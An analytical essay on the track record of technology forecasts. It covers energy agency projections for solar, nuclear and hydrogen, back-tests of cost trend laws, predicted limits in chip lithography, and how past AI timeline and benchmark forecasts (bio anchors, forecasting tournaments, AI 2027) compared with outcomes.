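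Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, is the most recent case. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects over three years and found that developers finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023. They blame rising costs, a shortage of customers willing to pay more for it than for ordinary hydrogen, and uncertainty about subsidies and rules.

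Of these figures, only the nuclear projection in the 2010 *Outlook* is comparable with the solar ones, because it comes from the same kind of scenario. The 2009 roadmap set out what the world should do to meet climate goals, and the hydrogen figure is based on plans that companies announced to attract partners and public money. The nuclear projection was off by a third at most, while the solar projection was nearly five times too low. An error that large is unlikely for a mature technology, though, because its existing plants stay in place.

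### Totals that hide their errors

Lopez and colleagues found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. If the total was about right but solar power was far too low, the agency must have projected too much from other sources, including coal. Pielke notes that the 2006–2008 editions projected a massive increase in coal power, and that the agency had cut this projection substantially by 2010.

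The total was also never a good test of the solar figures. Even in 2025, solar panels generated only a little over 8% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. For most of the period, a tenfold error in the solar figures would hardly have changed the total.

Since the 1990s, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published retrospective reviews that compare the main case in each past *Annual Energy Outlook* with what happened. The EIA points out that the main case generally assumes current laws and isn't a prediction. The errors in total energy consumption are usually a few per cent, and the errors in oil and gas prices are many times larger. In some of the early reviews, the EIA explained that it had underestimated how quickly drilling companies would find cheaper ways to produce oil and gas, which is an omitted accelerating factor.

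James Winebrake and Denys Sakva (2006), in *An evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, examined the errors by sector. For five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998, the average error in total consumption was only 0.1%, because errors in different sectors cancelled out. Forecasts for industry were too high by 5.9% on average, and those for transport were too low by 4.5%. Winebrake and Sakva found no sign that the forecasts for each sector had improved over two decades.

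The errors may not keep cancelling. Even while they do, a company that builds trucks or steel mills needs the sector figure.

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) examined long-range forecasts, made between 1950 and 1980, of US energy use in 2000. Most were far too high. The forecasters had not foreseen how well the economy could respond to the oil embargoes of the 1970s by using energy more efficiently. They also made their uncertainty ranges too narrow because they underestimated the importance of surprises that their models didn't include.

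Omitting the factor that accelerated efficiency gains caused errors in opposite directions. Efficient cars, buildings and factories spread faster than the forecasters expected, so the country needed fewer new power plants. A forecaster who missed this factor would therefore have been too optimistic about nuclear power.

The physicist Amory Lovins was one of the few people who got total US energy use in 2000 about right. In a 1976 scenario, he projected about 95 quadrillion British thermal units, and the actual figure was about 99. But he projected that small-scale renewable sources would supply roughly a third of that energy. All renewable sources together supplied about 6%, mostly from large dams and burning wood.

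### Small units and large plants

Flyvbjerg attributes the small cost overruns of solar farms to their modularity, which may also distinguish the technologies that agencies underestimated from those they overestimated. Jäger-Waldau points out that solar installations can range from a few watts to several gigawatts. Nuclear reactors and carbon capture plants, by contrast, are very large.

The size of a technology's units can affect how fast it spreads as well as what it costs. Thousands of households and companies can each decide to install solar panels, so no single refusal stops the market. A nuclear programme depends on a handful of decisions, which a change of government or one accident can reverse. A forecaster who ignores this difference will underestimate the deployment of small units and overestimate that of large plants.

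Some evidence for the effect of unit size comes from technologies other than solar and nuclear. In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (2020), Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared many energy technologies and found that those with smaller units tended to spread faster and get cheaper more quickly. They did not examine whether forecasters had expected this, so forecasts may already have allowed for it.

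Analysts also drew the contrast after seeing which technologies had succeeded, and some cases don't fit. Lovins favoured small units in 1976 and greatly overestimated how fast they would spread over the next 24 years. Electrolysers for green hydrogen come in factory-made stacks that can be combined much like solar panels, but forecasts for them have been too high so far. The difference may be that solar panels had early customers willing to pay for them, whereas most buyers of hydrogen can get it more cheaply from natural gas.

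Another possible explanation is the rule of counting only stated policies. Governments announce reactors, capture plants and hydrogen strategies long before anyone builds them, so a modeller who takes announcements at face value will include many that never happen. The same modeller will leave out the solar panels that a factory owner in Pakistan will buy in five years because they have become cheap, since nobody announces such purchases in advance. On this view, the direction of the error depends on whether a technology needs an official plan, which is often but not always related to its size. This would explain the hydrogen forecasts better than size does, but it wouldn't explain why Greenpeace's solar forecasts were too low.

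Current projections for solar power will help test these explanations. The IEA expects the world to add 632 GW in 2030, almost exactly as much as in 2025, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. Over 2026–2031, the IEA forecasts additions of 3.6 TW, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030. If falling costs still matter more than the midday glut and the loss of subsidies, the IEA's forecast will again be much too low. If they don't, its critics' forecast will be more than 50% too high.

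## Back-tests of cost and performance trends

Forecasters of renewable energy could have extended past cost trends, a much simpler method than the agencies' models. Researchers have back-tested this method on dozens of technologies by applying it to the data available at an earlier date and comparing the forecast with what followed.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time. If p₀ is the cost today, the cost after t years is

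p(t) = p₀·e^(μt),

where μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond estimated μ at −0.10 for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Seventeen years at that rate, to 2030, gives 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15.

Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing and links cost to production instead of time. Each doubling of cumulative production (all the units ever made) cuts the cost by the same share. If x is cumulative production as a multiple of today's, the formula is

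p(x) = p₀·x^ω.

For a technology that gets 25% cheaper with each doubling, 2^ω = 0.75, so ω is about −0.42.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows at a constant rate. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a cost that falls 25% per doubling falls about 9% a year, and a forecaster who fitted cost against time alone would measure the same 9%. (In general μ = ωr, where r is the growth rate of cumulative production.) The forecasts differ only if production growth changes. If cumulative production started doubling every 18 months, Wright's law would predict a fall of 17% a year, and Moore's law would still predict 9%.

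Past data rarely show whether costs follow cumulative production (Wright's law) or time (Moore's law). *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology studied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed that Wright's law can forecast clearly better than Moore's only if the growth of production fluctuates a lot, which it seldom does. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since higher production can lower prices and lower prices can raise production.

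### Forecasting from every past date

Nagy and colleagues back-tested six formulas on cost data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For each past date, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A third formula, which combined the two so that cost depended on both time and production, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. With so few data points, the fit to the extra variable mostly reflected chance patterns in the years used. Adding a factor that affects cost can therefore make a forecast worse if there is too little data to measure the factor's effect.

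The errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they measured the rate of change over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, in logarithms, is

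K²·(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the size of a typical year's random fluctuation and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from having measured the rate imperfectly, an error that grows every year the forecaster relies on it. With m = 5, the typical error is 1.1 K after one year, 5.5 K after ten and 10 K after twenty.

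The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for this, after which it matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. For solar panels, the adjusted formula gives about a two-in-three chance that the 2030 price will be within a factor of 2.8 of $0.15, and about a 5% chance that it will be above the 2013 price.

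They also tested whether the errors were mostly in one direction. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

The evidence for the second finding is thin. Judging by the series lengths Farmer and Lafond list, only 20 of the 53 technologies have enough data to test a 12-year forecast, and only nine for a 20-year forecast. Nearly half of the 20-year forecasts are for the price of American milk, which has by far the longest series. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight doesn't change their results much. The finding of no bias at shorter horizons is also limited, because the errors are so large that a modest bias would be hard to detect.

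### How a rule without causes can be nearly unbiased

Lafond and colleagues name research spending, patents, raw material prices, economies of scale and international trade as influences that simple models like these two laws leave out. Omitting steady influences does not harm the forecasts, because the measured slope already includes their effect.

New influences cause errors, but they push different technologies in different directions. A shortage makes one metal expensive in the same decade that a new process makes a plastic cheap. Across dozens of unrelated products the errors largely cancel, so the forecasts are "nearly unbiased" on average, although any single one may be badly wrong.

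Starting a forecast from the latest cost also helps. Farmer and Lafond's method treats each unexpected change in cost as permanent, so an unexpected drop carries over into the next forecast. Nagy and colleagues started from the fitted trend line instead. Expensive materials had recently pushed solar costs above that line, so their forecast dropped sharply in its first year, as if the rise would reverse at once.

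The rules also leave the forecaster little room for opinions. Extending a line doesn't require judging whether a further fall is plausible, which removes one possible source of error.

The tests of Wright's law make it look more accurate than it would be in real forecasting, because they used the actual later production figures. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to predict solar production first, and the main agencies' projections were several times too low.

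### Experts and detailed models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, by Meng and colleagues, compares expert forecasts of 2019 costs with forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws for the same six energy technologies. In an expert elicitation, specialists give a median cost at a future date, along with low and high values that they think costs are unlikely to go beyond. According to CMCC, the forecasts were made at most ten years ahead.

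The trend rules' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' medians for five of the six technologies. The trend rules' ranges also included the actual cost much more often, partly because the experts gave narrower ranges. But both methods were mostly too pessimistic, so the trend rules were also biased in this test.

Detailed models of the energy system did far worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and every projection was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall and the actual rate to an 80% fall. Solar costs had fallen by roughly 10% a year for decades, and continuing that trend would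 have given a fall of about 65%, which is also too small but much closer.

Way and colleagues also back-tested Wright's law on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. For the first three, most later costs were within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The electrolyser data were short and erratic, so those forecasts were less accurate and had wide ranges. The detailed models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels, whose prices have no long-run trend for a forecast to miss.

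Ryan Wiser and his colleagues surveyed wind specialists in 2015 and checked their forecasts five years later. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand et al., 2021) reports that the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28–36% between 2014 and 2019, and that of offshore wind power by 28–49%. Both fell much further than the typical expert had expected even in a low-cost scenario, which was meant to have only a 10% chance of being too high.

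Onshore wind costs fell by 35–46% with each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-run rate, so extrapolating the long-run rate would have produced about as large an error as the experts made. For offshore wind, extrapolation would have done worse than the experts. Some studies had found costs rising between 2000 and 2014, and extending that trend would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected costs to start falling and underestimated only how fast. *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), Berkeley Lab's summary for general readers, concludes that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong.

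Wiser and colleagues think that cheap loans and cheap steel explain only a little of the onshore forecast error, perhaps 5% of the cost. They suggest that the experts underestimated how quickly turbines would grow and the pressure from competitive auctions, which replaced fixed payments in many countries. By 2019, 31% of the way through the period to 2030, turbines had already achieved 44–48% of the growth expected for the whole period. The experts had named turbine size as the most important driver of lower costs, so they had included this factor but misjudged how quickly it would act.

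The more accurate experts had generally predicted lower costs and given wider ranges. Nearly everyone had been too pessimistic, so it is no surprise that the optimists did better, and this doesn't show that optimists will do better next time. When Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were about half those made in 2015.

Experts have instead been too optimistic about the cost of nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite a review which found that US cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Experts may expect too little change in either direction, since nuclear costs rose while solar and wind costs fell. But nuclear forecasters often had an interest in low estimates, which may explain the error just as well.

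It may help to ask experts an easier question than how fast a technology will get cheaper. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then use the record of technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast the design will get cheaper. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

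### Predicted limits

Detailed models often include Wright's law but still project slow progress because modellers add limits. They do this because the models select the cheapest technologies, often with future costs known in advance, and would otherwise build solar panels implausibly fast. One common limit is a minimum, or floor, cost. But solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors in published models, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors. Models also limit how quickly companies can build new plants. Way and colleagues accept that these limits probably exist but say that nobody knows where they are. Both kinds of limit can only make projections for renewables more pessimistic.

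Chipmaking has a longer history of predicted limits. Optical lithography shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist. Printing smaller patterns makes better chips. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977 and why it was still dominant.

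The predictions rested on a formula from physics,

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and the manufacturing process. Experts thought that 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) was about the shortest practical wavelength, and that k was about 1.

They also thought that lenses couldn't get much larger. A larger lens prints finer patterns but has a shallower depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp. The depth is 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)², and chipmakers needed it to be three times the size of the smallest feature, which is k × wavelength / (numerical aperture). With k = 1, the ratio of depth to feature size is 0.5 / (numerical aperture), which equals three when the aperture is 0.167. At a wavelength of 0.24 microns, the smallest possible feature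 was then 0.24 / 0.167, or about 1.4 microns.

None of these experts had the physics wrong, but every number except the wavelength later changed:

| Assumptions | Numerical aperture | k | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 microns |
| Chipmakers accept a depth equal to the feature size | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| Better resists and process control as well | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

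The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon entered the business and made larger lenses than experts had thought possible. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only as large as the feature itself, and chemists improved the resists. The experts had left out these accelerating factors because they assumed that lenses, factories and resists would stay as they were. Henderson argues that people in a mature industry take such things so much for granted that they no longer notice they are making assumptions.

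Experts kept predicting the end of optical lithography. When Henderson wrote, they put its limit at about 0.2 microns and implied that a successor would take over at the leading edge within three or four years. Levinson (2002), in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, reported that the industry was clearly approaching the physical limits and, without a new invention, would need a successor such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the 45-nanometre generation of chips. According to a 2016 abstract for EIPBN, a conference on making very small structures, EUV had once been forecast for that generation but was still struggling to enter volume production. The industry has since adopted EUV, and Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, reports that a question at the main lithography conference was whether it was the last usable wavelength.

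Forecasters expected optical lithography to reach its limits sooner than it did, because they overlooked factors that would speed its progress. They also expected its rivals to arrive too soon, because they overlooked obstacles such as the difficulty of making accurate masks for X-rays. Neither error would have much affected a forecast of the chips themselves, which kept improving.

A predicted limit can also be self-fulfilling. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, an alternative to optical lithography. If enough companies had moved their money out of optical machines, those machines might have stopped improving, and historians would have attributed this to the wavelength of light rather than to the lack of investment.

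Henderson chose this case because the technology outlived its predicted end, so it doesn't show how often predicted limits fail. Some predicted limits have better support. Farmer and Lafond argue that coal power can't get much cheaper because fuel makes up about 40% of its cost. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and power plants already turn about a third of its energy into electricity, so even doubling that share would only halve the fuel bill. Solar panels achieve a twofold gain in about seven and a half years. This argument also assumes that something will stay fixed, in this case the price of coal, but more than a century of prices supports that assumption, whereas the lithographers relied on a few recent years of practice.

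### Survivors and breaks in trend

Most of the technologies in these back-tests succeeded. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data. This requirement excludes products that their makers abandoned after four years or that never reached the market.

Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, and crude oil. They based this decision on each technology's complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A trend forecaster would be too optimistic about a technology that got cheaper for eight years and then stopped, and this rule tends to remove such technologies. The slight optimism they found at long horizons would therefore probably have been larger for a forecaster who didn't know which technologies would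 keep improving.

The dropped technologies are also more typical than the ones that stayed. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Only a select group of technologies improves exponentially at a steady rate, and the good record of trend rules applies to that group.

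Trends may break less often in the sample than they do in general. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised raw material prices for many of the products. If they had run ten years longer, forecasts made in the late 1960s would probably have looked much too optimistic.

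Shared changes in policies and markets probably made costs fall faster than before for the energy technologies that Meng and colleagues tested. Forecast errors that cancel out across unrelated products over many decades don't cancel out within one sector at one time. A trend rule can therefore be unbiased in Farmer and Lafond's sample but too pessimistic about nearly every technology that an energy planner cares about.

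Trends in other fields have also both sped up and slowed down. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into space has followed Wright's law almost perfectly, but with faster progress since about 2010. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the number of components on a chip first doubled every year and later only every two years. Over much longer periods, information technology has improved faster than exponentially, according to research that Nagy and colleagues cite, so a fixed exponential rate would eventually be too slow.

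Few data series cover a period when production stopped growing exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues note that their database has too few to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. Solar power may soon provide such a case. If yearly additions stay near their 2025 level, cumulative production will take longer and longer to double. Wright's law then predicts that costs will fall more and more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate.

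A cost series also begins only when a product goes on sale. Because solar panels already existed and their cost was already falling, back-tests can measure how well a forecaster would have predicted the year they fell below a dollar per watt, but not how well anyone would have predicted the first solar panel.

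## How past AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can back-test a forecast of human-level AI the way Farmer and Lafond back-tested forecasts of solar panel prices, because human-level AI doesn't exist yet. But some forecasters published every part of their calculations, so analysts can compare each part with what happened later. Others made short-range predictions, many of which analysts can now check.

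### The growth rate in Cotra's model

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. It estimated the gap between the computation used to train existing AI systems and the computation transformative AI would need, then divided that gap by the rate at which it was expected to close. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of that year, had taken about 10^23 operations. Cotra made several guesses at what transformative AI would need, called "anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. As Epoch AI explains, she kept 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, which can only make the forecast later.

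In the February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with the record. He drew on John Crox's 2025 check of Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson had assumed much the same growth as Cotra, and Crox compared it with Epoch AI's later measurements.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
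| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 follows from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears in both columns.)

Alexander estimates the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, closing the gap takes about 22 years, and at a factor of 10.7 it takes less than 12. Cotra's full calculation was more complicated and gave a later date than this division, but it depends on the growth rate in the same way.

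Algorithms account for most of the difference. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition models from 2012–2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year.

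Cotra then slowed this rate. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow image test but not at transformative AI, because it did not exist yet. Progress would have to carry over from other tasks, and might have to happen separately in vision, language and movement. She said there was massive room for judgement in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

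Every difficulty she listed was a reason to expect slower progress. One reason to expect faster progress became clear only later. The measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and it is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, so algorithmic progress on it was probably slower than on frontier AI, which is hard.

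Measured in orders of magnitude, about half of the shortfall in Cotra's forecast of effective compute came from the published rate of algorithmic progress she started with, which was too low for frontier AI. About a quarter came from her decision to slow that rate further. The last quarter came from physical computation, probably mostly because the forecast left out the growing length of training runs. Davidson left this out too, though both were close on spending and chip prices. An omitted factor therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the error, and the rest came from underestimating algorithmic progress, which the model did include.

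Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy added a factor that Cotra had knowingly left out, AI systems speeding up AI research. His model simulates software and hardware research alongside growing investment. Adding this factor moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043. But Davidson kept the low growth rate, and according to Alexander, the effect he added had barely begun by early 2026, so that effect can't explain why progress had already been faster than both models predicted.

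When Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of about 2030, which Alexander notes is close to what forecasters now believe. Faster growth in effective compute explains only part of the shift, from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from Crox's judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the estimate of how much computation full automation would need. The agreement with current opinion is therefore weaker support for Alexander's account than it first appears. Current opinion is also only a forecast, and 2052 could still turn out to be right.

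### Whether one wrong number explains the error

Alexander partly defends Cotra's forecast. He thinks the method worked, because AI did improve with effective compute, but one badly estimated parameter spoiled the result. One of the anchors counted all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Such strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the forecast date.

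Harsher critics on LessWrong argued that a method that takes nematodes seriously is too far removed from its subject, and that its errors cancelled out by luck. They compared it to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth next year after balancing a 10% chance of the Second Coming against a 10% chance of help from aliens, and whose forecast therefore deserves no trust.

They also disputed Alexander's claim that no new paradigm had appeared. Around 2024, AI companies began letting models do much more computation while answering a question. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. Alexander replied that this change affected something Cotra wasn't measuring and was probably too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter added that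 the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gives a one-time gain rather than a faster trend.

Another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a problem with Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays his point that the estimate was based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they can't show how far the field had got in 2020.

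Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that the model allowed for only one route. He argued that if the existing approach needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find another one first. A second route matters much more over thirty years than over six. If a different approach had an independent 25% chance of succeeding by some date in the early 2040s, and Cotra's distribution gave a one-third chance by then, the combined chance would be 50%, making that date the median. Alexander accepts that Yudkowsky's conclusion was right, although the existing approach turned out to be the fast one.

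A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance. If she had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The commenter accused her of ordinary motivated thinking rather than dishonesty, and noted that in 2022, when she moved her median to 2040, she credited reflection and conversation more than new events.

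Alexander answered that she had little choice, since only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed, and that her forecast would still have been far too late if she had adjusted the study's rate upward. The commenter replied that the 2022 revision made about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start. Neither could settle the question. But if the commenter is right, the result depends on what respectable people believed in 2020, and correcting the parameters would not have fixed the forecast.

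Cotra's published distribution was too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that she entered variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values when they should have been distributions that change over time. Using a range for the rate of algorithmic progress would have shown how strongly the forecast date depended on it.

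### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, let forecasters learn within a year or two whether they were right. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects). Scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected, and when Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023, the forecasts were again too low.

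Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in both accounts, but the accounts differ on who did worst. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt were best calibrated. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments, were furthest off, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did.

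A larger exercise gives a fairer comparison because it also covered other technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group placed on what actually happened.

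| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four misses were in the same direction. They are far from independent, since the same few language models caused them all.

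The participants overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were at least 30 times too high, at 0.32 million tonnes for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. A general tendency to be cautious about technology can't explain both these errors and the same forecasters' underestimates of AI progress.

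The experts had placed two and a half times as much probability on the AI results as the other group, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The institute cautions that the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

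### A survey of enthusiasts

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people at the start of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or the AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI published the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
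|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
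| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two, and too high on one, so people who expect fast progress can make roughly unbiased benchmark forecasts a year ahead. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, while the survey was still open.

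Respondents who underestimated Cybench scores often reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending the recent trend. Some also thought companies would hesitate to publish scores that advertised their models' hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected scores to climb quickly towards the ceiling because companies were competing on that test, but scores stalled at about 81%.

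The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, only partly because its starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in the year, but even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The respondents were among the most bullish people in the world on near-term AI, and they didn't foresee how much customers would pay for it.

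The survey also asked about the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Forecasters put the chance of a rise at 60% for hacking and 65% for autonomy, and both levels rose. They put it at only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that level rose too. Many had pictured a model inventing a new weapon, and overlooked that a model could also reach the higher level by helping a beginner with a known one.

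Over one year, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later, so their accuracy doesn't show which group is right about the date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on course for 2030, the respondents' median date, but respondents with later dates made equally good benchmark forecasts. They may believe that benchmarks measure less of what matters.

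### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, had made an earlier forecast that held up well. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called it "frighteningly accurate", though that is an overall impression rather than a count of hits and misses.

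His group's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares how fast each quantity moved in 2025 with the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Progress was uneven compared with the scenario. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly on schedule.

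The score depends on how the group averages the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computation, so they weigh heavily in the plain average of 75% and the plain median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category, because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computation will achieve. That seems right, and it shows that the inputs to AI progress grew about as fast as in the scenario, while several of the results lagged.

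The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was one of the results that lagged behind the forecast. The group had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, and by the end of the year it had only reached about the level they thought it had started from. The evidence on its size is poor. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed later estimated that AI had about doubled their coding productivity, but people are bad at judging such gains.

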